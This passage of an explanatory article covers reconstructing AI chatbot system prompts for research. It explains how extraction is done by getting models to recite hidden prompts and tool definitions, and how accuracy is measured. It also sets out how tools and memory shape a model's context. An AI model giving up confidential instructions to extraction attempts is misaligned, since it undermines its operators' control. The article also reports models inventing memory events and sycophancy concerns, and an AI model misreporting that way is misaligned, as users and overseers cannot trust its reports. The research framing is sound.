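A company could even plant a false prompt. TechBriefly reports that Hacker News users suspected the August GPT-5 leak was a decoy, or a "canary", a text with distinctive wording that lets its owner trace copies. They had no evidence. Willison had observed a few days earlier that OpenAI barely tried to hide its prompts, so a decoy would be an odd choice.

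### What extraction experiments have measured

Researchers can measure accuracy by writing the hidden prompt themselves and comparing it with what comes out. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2023 with 11 models and 853 test prompts. They counted successes in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the true prompt p to appear word for word in the extracted guess g. An approximate match requires

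LCS(p, g) / |p| ≥ 0.9

where |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

For GPT-4, 86% of extractions were approximate matches but only 63% were exact. For GPT-3.5, 88% were approximate and 47% exact. In many cases, the extraction recovered nearly all of the prompt but still got at least one sentence wrong, even though many of these prompts were very short. The 90% threshold is also lenient for a replay, because a 1,000-token prompt could be missing 100 tokens, enough for several whole rules. Both measures ignore additions, so a guess that contains the entire prompt plus a page of invented rules still counts as a success.

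Zheng and colleagues tested newer models in January 2026, using a program that tries different approaches until one works. They reached 41 models through an API and reported success with all of them. Their definition of success is loose, however. They turned each extracted text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

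Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if different attempts on the same model had an average similarity of at least 0.7. The score measures agreement between attempts, which they acknowledge is not the same as accuracy.

Only 2% of the results were verbatim, all from Grok. Another 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% gave little beyond the model's identity and generic principles such as being helpful and harmless. Many of the 41 models may have had no substantial system prompt to reveal, since a plain API call often contains none, and would then have been describing their training.

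Zheng and colleagues also ran tests with prompts they knew. Without any defense, the average similarity between the extracted and the true text was 0.72 across four models, ranging from 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast. For two programming tools with public source code, the best scores were 0.92 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Two texts on the same subject can score high even if one permits what the other forbids, so a similarity of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the words are right, or guarantee that a replay would produce the same behavior.

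None of these experiments measures accuracy on the prompts of current chat apps. The test prompts were shorter, and most of the targets were models accessed through an API. The closest case is Zhang and colleagues' extraction of a prompt from Claude 3, which they could compare with an official text.

### Agreement between sessions

The simplest check on a leak is to extract the text again in new conversations. Willison tried several approaches on study mode, got the same result each time, and concluded that the prompt was probably real. The Gemini user on Google's forum similarly reasoned that a model would be unlikely to make up the same thing repeatedly. Another user in that thread later posted part of a tool description from Gemini 2.5 Pro that matched the earlier one almost word for word, and had apparently obtained it before finding the thread.

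Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how much of the true prompt each extraction contained, based on how well many extractions agreed. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time for nearly all the language models they examined. Agreement is therefore good evidence that an extracted text comes from a real prompt.

Agreement between extractions is much weaker evidence that the text is complete. All three of Zei33's September texts have a short instruction to write plain text to the memory tool, but none contains the ban on JSON that the August text repeats three times. OpenAI may have deleted the ban, or ChatGPT may have left it out each time, perhaps because a model condensing a prompt drops repetitions first. More extractions of the same kind would not show which happened, because they would probably lack the ban too.

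A model's answers can also be consistent but false. Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one however the question was phrased. All 11 still passed the consistency test. Each model's answers agreed because they came from the same weights, which were presumably trained on text from other companies' models.

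Agreement between sessions is evidence of accuracy only if the sessions are independent. If memory is on, ChatGPT may reuse text from an earlier conversation. If search is on, two sessions may find the same web page. It is best to use several accounts with both features off, ideally with different people doing the extraction. Differences between accounts may also show which parts of the prompt depend on settings.

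### Facts that only the prompt supplies

A stronger check is to ask the model about something it could know only from its prompt. The current date is the standard example, because a model's training ends before anyone uses it. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 gave the correct date in response to an API call that did not contain it, so some hidden text must have supplied it.

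Wrong facts are especially useful for testing leaked prompts. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024. OpenAI's documentation gives August 2025. June 2024 is also the cutoff in the leaked GPT-5 texts, and a model is unlikely to arrive at exactly that wrong month by itself. The leaked ChatGPT text for GPT-5.4 Thinking has August 2025, so the app and the API may have used different prompts for models with almost the same name.

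The August text's mistake of recommending Japanese fonts for Korean documents could serve the same purpose. If ChatGPT made the same mistake with search off and without seeing the leak, that would be good evidence that the line is genuine. The evidence would be weaker now because the leak has been online for more than a year and newer models may have trained on it.

Researchers can also check whether a chatbot behaves as the leaked prompt instructs. After the GPT-5 leak, a Hacker News user asked ChatGPT for the words of "The Star-Spangled Banner", and it refused on copyright grounds, although the song is long out of copyright. This fits the leaked ban on song lyrics. But OpenAI could have trained the same caution into the model, and other users in the thread got lyrics easily. A model does not always follow its instructions, so a failed test does not show that the instruction is missing from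 the real prompt.

Each probe confirms at most one line of the leaked prompt. A correct date does not verify the 1,400 lines that follow it. Probes also cannot detect omitted rules, because researchers can only ask about lines already in the leaked text.

### Comparison with an official text

Researchers can check every sentence of a leaked prompt when an official text is available, as it is for Claude's core prompt, Grok's 2025 templates, and programming tools with public source code.

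In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt in several languages, and the versions agreed after translation into English. An Anthropic employee had posted a version of the Claude 3 prompt nine days before the date in their extraction. The two texts mostly matched, but the extraction lacked three sentences from the posted version and had an extra sentence about being unable to open links.

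The three missing sentences told Claude to help with tasks that express widely held views even if it disagreed with those views, to avoid stereotypes (including of majority groups), and to give careful, objective information on controversial topics. A study of political bias that relied on the extracted text would have omitted the instructions most relevant to it.

Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic may have changed the prompt between the two dates, in which case the extraction was accurate. Anthropic may also have given Sonnet a different prompt from the one it posted, or Claude may have skipped the same passage in every language. A mismatch therefore counts as an error only if the official text applied to the same model on the same date, with the same search setting.

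Zheng and colleagues extracted the system prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast, which does not hide it, and found a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. The extracted prompt had the right tags and product details. The score alone does not show which sentences differ, so a line-by-line comparison would be more useful to someone planning a replay.

Leaked Claude texts are far longer than the published core prompt because they include tools and feature blocks. A word-for-word match between the core section of a leak and Anthropic's text is good but not conclusive evidence that the rest of the leak is accurate. Claude may have learned the published section in training or found it on the web. It could then reproduce that section perfectly while summarizing the sections that Anthropic has never published.

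### Statistical tests of a candidate prompt

The strictest check does not ask the model about its prompt at all. The researcher puts ordinary questions to the app, puts the same questions to an API model with the leaked text as its system prompt, and tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues proposed a test of this type, Prompt Detective, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). They designed it for a company that suspects another service of copying its prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the procedure and adapt it to detect political or religious steering:

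1. Choose n questions and collect k answers to each from both systems, which makes 2nk answers in total.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding, and average the embeddings for each system. Call the averages μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute the test statistic, s = cos(μ₁, μ₂). A low value means that the two systems answer differently.
4. For each question, pool the 2k answers, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of k. Compute the similarity again for these mixed groups. Repeat this many times.
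5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as s or lower.

If the prompts make no difference, it should not matter which system an answer came from, and s should look like a typical value from the shuffles. If s is lower than almost all of them, the systems differ. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 leads to the conclusion that the prompts are distinct. Otherwise the result is "insufficient evidence", which does not show that the prompts match.

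The number of possible shuffles determines the minimum number of answers. With k answers each from the app and the API, each question's answers can be divided into two equal groups in C(2k, k) ways, so n questions allow C(2k, k)ⁿ divisions. Swapping the two groups for every question leaves the similarity unchanged, so at least two divisions always score as low as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2 / C(2k, k)ⁿ. With five questions and one answer each, this is 2/32, or 0.06, so the test can never reach significance. With two answers each, it is 2/7,776, or 0.0003. Ten answers from the app and ten from the API can therefore be enough when the prompts differ drastically. Detecting small differences takes more answers; *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses 100 per question in one of its experiments.

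Kröger and Barkett asked five questions in each of their experiments. When they added a religious outlook to a short system prompt for GPT-4o, the test detected 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in 23 unchanged pairs. They also took the long Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a version with a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons between the two versions and none of the 13 in which the prompt stayed the same. These changes were large. Smaller changes, such as a missing formatting rule or a "should" in place of a "must", would be harder to detect, at least with questions about religion and politics.

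In other respects the test is too sensitive. Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues found detectable differences from even typing errors in a system prompt. A slightly imperfect leak could therefore fail the test and still be good enough for most research.

More seriously, the test assumes that both sides use the same model, which a researcher comparing ChatGPT with an API model cannot be sure of. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses similar methods to detect whether a company has compressed, fine-tuned or replaced a model, so a significant result may reflect one of these changes rather than an inaccurate prompt. Differences in tools, sampling settings or memory can also produce a significant result. With enough answers, the test will probably find a difference between almost any replay and the app, even if the leaked text is accurate.

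Two prompts can differ even when a test finds no significant difference. According to *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), a permutation test based on similarity scores can detect only the differences that those scores reflect. Prompt Detective compares averages, so it could miss the difference between a system that always gives moderate answers and one that alternates between two extremes. The questions also have to trigger the relevant instructions, since questions about abortion, for example, don't test the rules for making charts.

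The test is more useful for choosing between candidates. A researcher could replay Zei33's texts A, B and C with the same API model and compare each set of answers with answers collected from ChatGPT. Any mismatch between the app's model and the API's would affect all three comparisons, so the text with the highest similarity would be the best candidate for those questions. A faulty text could still score highest if its errors happened to offset a difference between the models. The ChatGPT answers also have to date from the same days as the leak, because nobody can collect them after OpenAI has changed the prompt.

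## Tool definitions and feature instructions

The core prompt that Anthropic publishes is only a small part of the text Claude receives in the app. Most of the rest is tool definitions and feature instructions.

### How much of the prompt concerns tools

In May 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who keeps a collection of leaked prompts on GitHub, got Claude to write out its whole system prompt. It came to 16,739 words, and nearly 80% of them concerned tools. It defined 14 tools, and the description of one, a Google Drive search tool, ran to more than 1,700 words. ChatGPT's system prompt for o4-mini had 2,218 words in total.

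In April 2026, after the release of Opus 4.7, Willison asked Claude to list all its tools with exact copies of their descriptions and parameters. Claude listed 23, including web search, a command line, tools for creating and editing files, a search of past conversations, and displays for maps, weather and recipes. Willison thinks these descriptions are arguably more important than the published prompt for anyone who wants to use the app fully.

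The leaked prompts for the Fable models are larger still. PaperAgent, in *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents*, puts the Fable 5 text of June 2026 at 1,585 lines and about 120 KB. Tool definitions take up roughly 46% of the lines, and about another 10% explain how Claude can write programs that call Claude through the API. A forum post, *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, counts 22 tool definitions. Black & White Path, in *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt Leaked*, puts the text at more than 27,000 tokens. Anthropic's published core prompt for the same model has about 20,000 characters, roughly a sixth of the leaked text.

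Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* lists the Fable 5.1 system prompt at 269 KB and 2,195 lines in September 2026. That is about 60,000 tokens at the same number of characters per token.

These figures are rough. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) describes a copy of the Fable 5 prompt from Johnson's collection that has 3,826 lines, more than twice as many as the other copy. Line counts depend on the collector's formatting. Sizes also depend on which features were on in the collector's account, so Anthropic did not necessarily double the prompt between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

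### What a tool definition contains

When a model calls a tool, the definition determines what it can request and in what form. Here is the web search tool from the May 2025 leak, slightly shortened and converted to the format of Anthropic's API:

```json
{
  "name": "web_search",
  "description": "Search the web",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
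        "description": "Search query"
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Define tools* explains the fields:

- `name` is what the model writes when it calls the tool. It can have up to 64 characters, which must be letters, digits, underscores or hyphens.
- `description` explains in plain text what the tool does, when to use it and how it behaves. Three words are enough here, but this is also the field that held 1,700 words for Google Drive.
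- `input_schema` lists the inputs in JSON Schema, a standard way of describing the structure of data. This tool has one required input, `query`, which must be a string.
- `input_examples`, which is optional and missing here, gives sample inputs. The API puts them in the prompt next to the schema.

Leaked definitions need small repairs before the API will accept them. The May 2025 leak labels the schema `parameters`, which a researcher must change to `input_schema`. Two of the 23 tools on Willison's list, `visualize:read_me` and `visualize:show_widget`, have a colon in their names, which the API does not allow. A researcher has to rename them and update any mention of them elsewhere in the prompt.

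### How the API turns definitions into text

An API request has separate fields for the tools and the system prompt, but the model receives them as one text. Anthropic's API builds it in this order:

1. A statement that Claude has access to a set of tools, followed by instructions for formatting a call.
2. The tool definitions.
3. The caller's own system prompt.
4. Settings for the tools.

A request that includes any tool has a system prompt, even if the researcher didn't write one. Anthropic counts both the automatically added prompt text and the tool definitions as input tokens, so researchers can measure how many tokens they add by sending the same message with and without the tools.

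The app probably builds its prompt in a similar way. A Claude user has published *&lt;functions&gt;*, a copy of the app's tool definitions as Claude recited them. The introduction Claude gave for them starts with the same sentence as the API's template, but Claude could have learned that sentence from Anthropic's documentation, so the match is weak evidence.

The position of the core prompt in the app is less clear. In the May 2025 leak, the general rules on behavior come at the end, after the tools. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a leak of the Claude 4 prompt from later that month, in which these rules come at the start. The API always puts tool definitions before the researcher's system prompt. A researcher could instead paste the definitions into the system prompt, in any order, but the API would then presumably treat a tool call as ordinary text.

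### Tools that load only after a search

Many definitions at once cause problems. In Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the company estimates that connecting five common workplace services takes about 55,000 tokens of definitions, and reports that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. Developers who use the API can therefore defer tools:

1. The developer sends every definition but marks some of them as deferred. The API leaves these out of the text that Claude reads at the start.
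2. Claude sees the remaining tools and a search tool.
3. When Claude needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and their inputs.
4. The API returns up to five matches by default and inserts their full definitions at that point in the conversation.
5. Claude calls the tool it wants. The definitions stay in the conversation, so it does not have to search for them again.

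Anthropic reports that this typically saves more than 85% of the tokens. In its internal tests with large sets of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

The Claude app seems to work the same way. In the published prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to call `tool_search` before concluding that it lacks access to things like the user's location, calendar or files. `tool_search` is also on Willison's list, so Claude may have had more than 23 tools, since it cannot list definitions that the app has not yet loaded. An extraction at the start of a chat would miss them too. Any rules in a deferred definition apply only after Claude has found the tool, which may never happen in a short conversation.

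A researcher who replays the Opus 4.7 core prompt by itself instructs the model to call a search tool it does not have. Anthropic's ready-made search tools for the API have other names, such as `tool_search_tool_regex`, but the API also lets researchers supply their own tool under the name used in the prompt.

### Rules outside the core prompt

The rules for ending conversations show what a feature block can contain. Fable 5.1 recited them to Willison, although they are missing from its published prompt. They cover two uses of the `end_conversation` tool. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude first checks that the user understands this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. According to Claude, these rules come after the core prompt, among other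 blocks for memory, past chats, web search and citations, file creation, and artifacts, which are documents and small apps that Claude makes inside a chat.

According to Claude, Anthropic kept the tool for ending conversations and now requires more patience than the single warning in the published prompt for Fable 5. The automated summary in Willison's archive, which covers only published text, describes the old procedure as replaced by a passage about not apologizing to rude users. A study that used the published text to test Claude's reaction to abuse would be testing a model that cannot end the conversation.

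Researchers could also mistake a rule for new when it first appears in a published prompt, even though unpublished tool instructions already contained it. In September 2026 Anthropic added a ban on reproducing song lyrics to the published prompt for Fable 5.1. Willison noticed that this came within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. He had already found a ban on lyrics in the Claude 4 leak of May 2025, among 6,471 tokens of unpublished search instructions. Sankrityayan describes a similar ban in the leaked text for Fable 5, although that model's published core prompt has none. The ban was probably new for chats with search off, but users with search on had probably been subject to it for more than a year.

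Other changes never appear in the published text. Breunig (2026) compared leaked prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. The search instructions for Fable 5 set one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as a good answer needs, and no more. Breunig suspects that Claude had been following the numbers too literally. This change could affect any measure of how many sources Claude consults, and a researcher who compared only the two published core prompts would miss it.

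### What changes when a definition is missing

Tool definitions most directly affect which actions the model treats as available. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when a request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. Without the definition, Claude has to answer from memory or decline. Anthropic also advises developers that one light instruction, "Use the tools to investigate before responding", makes Claude use its tools more often. A reconstruction with the right tools but the wrong instructions could therefore still lead Claude to search too much or too little.

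A researcher who leaves out tool text also leaves out rules of conduct. In the May 2025 leak, Anthropic told Claude to check with the user rather than assume it knew someone's email address when searching the user's Gmail. According to Sankrityayan's account of the Fable 5 leak, Claude may not choose a ride-hailing or booking service that the user hasn't named. Neither rule is in the published core prompt for Fable 5, but both would matter in a study of how carefully Claude acts on users' behalf.

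The missing text also changes the prompt's length and the position of its rules. The Fable 5 core prompt has about 5,000 tokens, and the full leaked text has more than 27,000. If researchers replay the core prompt alone, its rules make up the whole system prompt and come right before the user's message. In the app, tens of thousands of tokens of other instructions may come between those rules and the user's message.

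Text in a system prompt can affect answers even when it has little to do with the question. Writing about the Claude 4 prompt, Willison observed that models tend to bring up what is in their instructions because the instructions are often much longer than the user's message. Specific examples can have a strong effect. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 included a sample request for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and a sample answer in which Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison entered the same request, Claude gave almost the same answer, including the axolotl. The unpublished blocks also contain many examples, so leaving those blocks out could change answers in ways that are hard to predict.

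### Three reconstructions of one chat

Suppose a researcher wants to reproduce a Fable 5 chat through the API. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the documentation page, gives the core prompt in English. In one part of the test, a user asks who currently leads a certain country. In the other, a user insults Claude for several turns.

In the core prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to answer questions about current officeholders with its latest information from before the end of January 2026, note that it may be out of date, and point the user to web search. Replaying the core prompt alone should therefore produce an answer much like one from an app chat with search off. Claude may suggest a search setting that does not exist in the API, but this doesn't matter if the researcher only reads the answer.

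The insults cause more trouble because Anthropic tells Claude in the core prompt that it can use the `end_conversation` tool, but the API request doesn't include that tool. Claude might ignore the instruction, say it is ending the conversation when it can't, or write something that looks like a tool call. A count of ended conversations would be zero only because the tool is missing. Deleting the sentence would remove the contradiction, but the researcher would no longer be replaying the published prompt.

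The core prompt alone is probably incomplete even for chats with search off, because an app user may still have file creation, artifacts or memory switched on, each with its own instructions.

**The core prompt with dummy tools.** A dummy tool has a definition but no working service behind it. The API makes dummy tools easy to set up because, as Anthropic explains, some tools run on its servers and others run on the caller's side. When the model calls a caller-side tool, the API passes the call to the caller's program, which can return anything as the result.

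Dummy tools work best when the researcher wants to measure the call itself. With a dummy `end_conversation` tool, the script only has to record the call and stop. The wording of the definition still matters, because a leaked version may contain errors, and one written by the researcher may make Claude quicker or slower to end a conversation than it is in the app.

A dummy search tool is harder to use because a search call is supposed to return results. If the script returns an error, Claude will probably tell the user that the search failed, which would be unusual in the app. If it returns a stored web page, the researcher has chosen Claude's evidence. Stopping at the call and recording only that Claude called the tool is safer, but leaves no answer to study. A search tool also contradicts the published core prompt, in which Anthropic has Claude recommend turning search on.

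With the published core prompt, it makes sense to leave out search and use dummy versions of the other tools. Tools that the test questions rarely trigger are good candidates for dummies, since including them makes the prompt's length and the model's view of its abilities more realistic without the tools having to return anything. The researcher should still log every call and report separately any answers that depended on an invented result. The feature blocks can go in the system field after the core prompt, where Fable 5.1 located them.

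**The core prompt with the API's search tool.** Anthropic runs this tool on its own servers, so a researcher only has to name it in the request. This is the only one of the three reconstructions in which Claude can look up current information, such as who leads the country today, but its core prompt is still the version for chats with search off. Claude may search immediately, or it may answer from memory and recommend a search instead of running one. The contradictory instructions may cause the second response, which app users with search on might never see.

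The search instructions are missing too. In the app, they cover when to search, how many calls to make, how much to quote and how to cite sources. Without them, a study that counts searches or checks quotations would measure how Claude uses the API's search tool by default. Adding the leaked search block would help, but the researcher would also have to remove the advice about turning search on from the core prompt. Using a leaked copy of the full prompt from a chat with search on would avoid that edit, but the core section would then not be an official text.

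The search tool may also differ. Anthropic gives its API tools dated version names, such as `web_search_20250305`, and the app may use another version. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* cautions that the leaked prompt seems to describe the chat app, and that Claude may have different tools and policies elsewhere. A leaked description of the app's search tool may therefore not accurately describe the API's tool.

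## Memory, settings and account state

Two users with the same model and the same features switched on get the same tool definitions. The app then adds text specific to each user: stored facts, summaries of past chats, custom instructions (standing requests written in the settings), a chosen personality, and details such as location and subscription plan.

### How ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. In the GPT-5 prompt that leaked in August 2025, which Dejan reproduces, they depend on a tool named `bio`:

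1. The user asks ChatGPT to remember something, or mentions a fact that is likely to stay useful.
2. ChatGPT writes a plain-text note to the tool. Most notes begin with "User" or the user's name.
3. The app shows the note to the user and stores it.
4. In later conversations, the app inserts the stored notes under the heading "Model Set Context", and the model reads them with the rest of its context.
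5. If the user wants ChatGPT to drop a fact, it writes a note that begins with "Forget".

Users seldom ask ChatGPT to save these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 80 people who had requested their ChatGPT records under European privacy law and donated them. Only 4% of the 2,050 notes followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". The true share of requested notes may be higher, because a search for set phrases misses requests that are worded differently or written in other languages.

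The leaked prompt bars ChatGPT from storing health information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their notes. The figure is rough because GPT-4o did the labeling and matched the human annotators only 74% of the time. Even so, the rules in a prompt don't reliably show what an account's memory contains.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds a profile from past chats. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's study of two accounts, lists five sections that followed the saved notes: response preferences, past topics, facts about the user, recent conversations and usage data. The recent conversations section covered about 40 chats and included everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies.

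Willison (2025) extracted similar sections in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*. The usage data included Willison's country, the Plus plan, the iPhone app, the local hour, the age of the account in weeks, and the share of earlier conversations that each model had handled. If the extract is accurate, the context that came with a question varied with the device and the time of day.

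Extraction is no more reliable for memory, settings and account state than for the rest of the prompt. In one test, ChatGPT listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. It also sometimes moved items from the profile into the list of saved notes.

The structure from 2025 may also be out of date. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of the background process, which it calls dreaming. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT now revises its memories as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip the user took in July. An account's context can therefore change between two tests even if nobody has used the account in between.

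OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as further sources ChatGPT can draw on. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to help with an answer. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and sometimes a list of sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete. Pasting the summary into an API call would therefore reproduce only part of what the app might use.

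The subscription plan matters too. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the company notes that answers on the free plan draw on fewer past chats.

Account settings can also change the fixed part of the prompt. God of Prompt's *ChatGPT System Prompt* (2025) has a text from 24 August 2025 in which a short statement that the `bio` tool is disabled replaces the long rules for it. The source is a marketing site, but the text is what one would expect from an account with memory switched off. The personality setting probably changes the prompt too.

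### Claude and Gemini

On paid plans, Claude can search past chats with two tools. Willison had Claude list its tools, and it named these two as `conversation_search` and `recent_chats`. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so a researcher can see when Claude consulted an old chat.

The other function is memory, which is on by default for individual users, including those on the free plan. Until Anthropic changed it in the summer of 2026, the app wrote one summary of a user's chats, updated it every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project. Some Enterprise customers still have the older version. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics while the user is chatting and can use them in the next conversation. Anthropic does not say whether the app inserts every topic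 into a new chat or only the relevant ones.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics in memory. Users can allow it to, so two people who have told Claude the same things may get different contexts.

Gemini's memory depends on the Keep Activity setting, which saves chats to the user's Google account and is on by default for adults. Gemini builds a profile from those chats. Since November 2026, paying users in the US have been able to read and edit a summary of that profile (Engadget, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). Switching memory off stops Gemini from adding new facts but does not delete the old ones.

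Users can also connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history to Gemini. This data would not all fit in the model's context, so Google's software picks out the items that seem relevant to the question. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) calls this step context packing. If someone asks about tires, Gemini might get the car model from an email and the tire size from a photo.

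### Why a published prompt cannot supply this text

In the notation used earlier, c is all the text that the software adds to a message m. It has a common part, c₀, and a personal part, u:

c = (c₀, u), where u = g(H, m, t)

H is everything the account has stored, including its settings, t is the time, and g is the company's method of choosing what to insert. A complete and accurate system prompt would give a researcher c₀. It may also show where u goes and which rules the model follows when it saves a note, but the notes exist only in users' accounts. Each user has their own H, and with context packing u also changes with each question.

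To predict how often an app shows some behavior among all its users, a researcher would have to average over accounts:

p(y | m) = Σ w(H) · p(y | m, c₀, g(H, m, t))

where w(H) is the share of users whose accounts contain H, and the model and settings stay fixed. Only the company knows w and g. A replay with no user text gives the answer for one value of H, an empty account, which may be common among new users and rare among regular ones.

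### The same questions in 800 accounts

Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure what this leaves out. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided evenly among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each participant pasted 13 questions, each into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. The API runs used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash at a temperature of 1.

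Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and college majors. On all nine, the answers from users' accounts were more varied than those from the API by three measures. As with Tesla, the share of answers that recommended the clothing company Patagonia fell, from 91% to 37%.

The other four questions came from a knowledge benchmark and a benchmark of basic moral judgment. On one knowledge question, users' sessions produced all four possible answers, including some that the API never gave. The investigators had picked benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so the result does not show how often users get a different answer to an ordinary test question.

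Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalization, but they did not test the same questions in the app with a new account, so they cannot separate personalization from the app's other effects. ChatGPT's system prompt and sampling settings could have made the answers more varied even for a user with no history. The 2026 audit supports this possibility, since it found a gap with personalization off.

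Each participant also asked each question only once. Let q be the probability that a given user's session names Tesla. The average of q over users is 35%, but q could be 35% for everybody, or 100% for about a third of users and zero for the rest. The total variance is the same in both cases:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

Here p is the average of q. The first term on the right measures the randomness within each account, and the second measures the differences between accounts, which personalization would explain. Estimating them separately requires several answers from each user.

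The sample has other weaknesses. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot. The investigators told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, so their accounts may have been more personalized than usual. The investigators also checked 50 of the chat links that participants had shared. Only 32 were usable, and four of those contained earlier conversation despite the instruction to start afresh.

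### How memory changes an answer

OpenAI has published pairs of answers that show the effect of memory. In one, a user asks what equipment an underwater camera needs for automatic flash control. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera and housing and recommends a specific trigger. In another, a user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore when its memory is outdated, and places near the user's home in California when its memory is updated.

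OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the feature, and its evaluations test whether ChatGPT uses a memory when it should, but not how often a memory affects an answer when it shouldn't. Willison saw this happen after asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, where Willison lives. Willison also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT already had the location from earlier chats.

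The stakes are higher for advice. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A test with an empty context could not detect this kind of failure, whether or not the allegation is true.

Memory might also affect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In their 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues tested for it by presenting each personal dispute in two versions with the blame reversed and counting how often the chatbot sided with the user in both. They switched memory off, so their result does not show whether ChatGPT sides more readily with someone it has a profile of. Memory could increase or reduce sycophancy, since the notes may record one user's request for encouragement and another's for blunt criticism.

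The API allows a cleaner experiment than the app because a researcher can send a question with and without a block of memories and change nothing else. This measures how that text affects the API's model, but not how often ChatGPT would have inserted it.

### Fresh accounts and temporary chats

Most app studies try to remove the personal text. For the 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues created new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and used a clean browser profile for each trial. These steps make results easier to repeat, but the results reflect what a new user with unusual settings would see. A new account still has a location, a device and a plan. The ChatGPT accounts in the audit were on the Enterprise plan, which is meant for organizations.

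If memory is on, a new account soon accumulates memories from its chats. Deleting each chat afterwards does not reliably remove them, because ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a memory after its source chat is gone. Pu and colleagues had to rely on deleting chats for ChatGPT Health because temporary chats were not available.

A temporary chat is simpler, but the settings it uses in ChatGPT have changed, so a study has to give the date and the option chosen. OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* describes a version that ignored memories but still followed custom instructions. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a choice between two modes on 27 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, "Personalized" can use memories, custom instructions and plugins, and "Unpersonalized" uses none of them.

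Even an unpersonalized chat may not be completely isolated from earlier ones. OpenAI may still use information from past conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. This exception is unimportant for most research, but in a study of suicidal users it could affect the answers being studied. A researcher who sends a hundred suicidal messages from one account may be creating the history that triggers it.

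According to Anthropic, Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it. Android Authority reports that Gemini's temporary chats lack personalized answers, connected apps and Gems (customized versions of Gemini). ChatGPT's unpersonalized mode also removes plugins. Differences between a temporary chat and a normal one can therefore come from missing tools as well as missing memory.

### Synthetic profiles and donated memories

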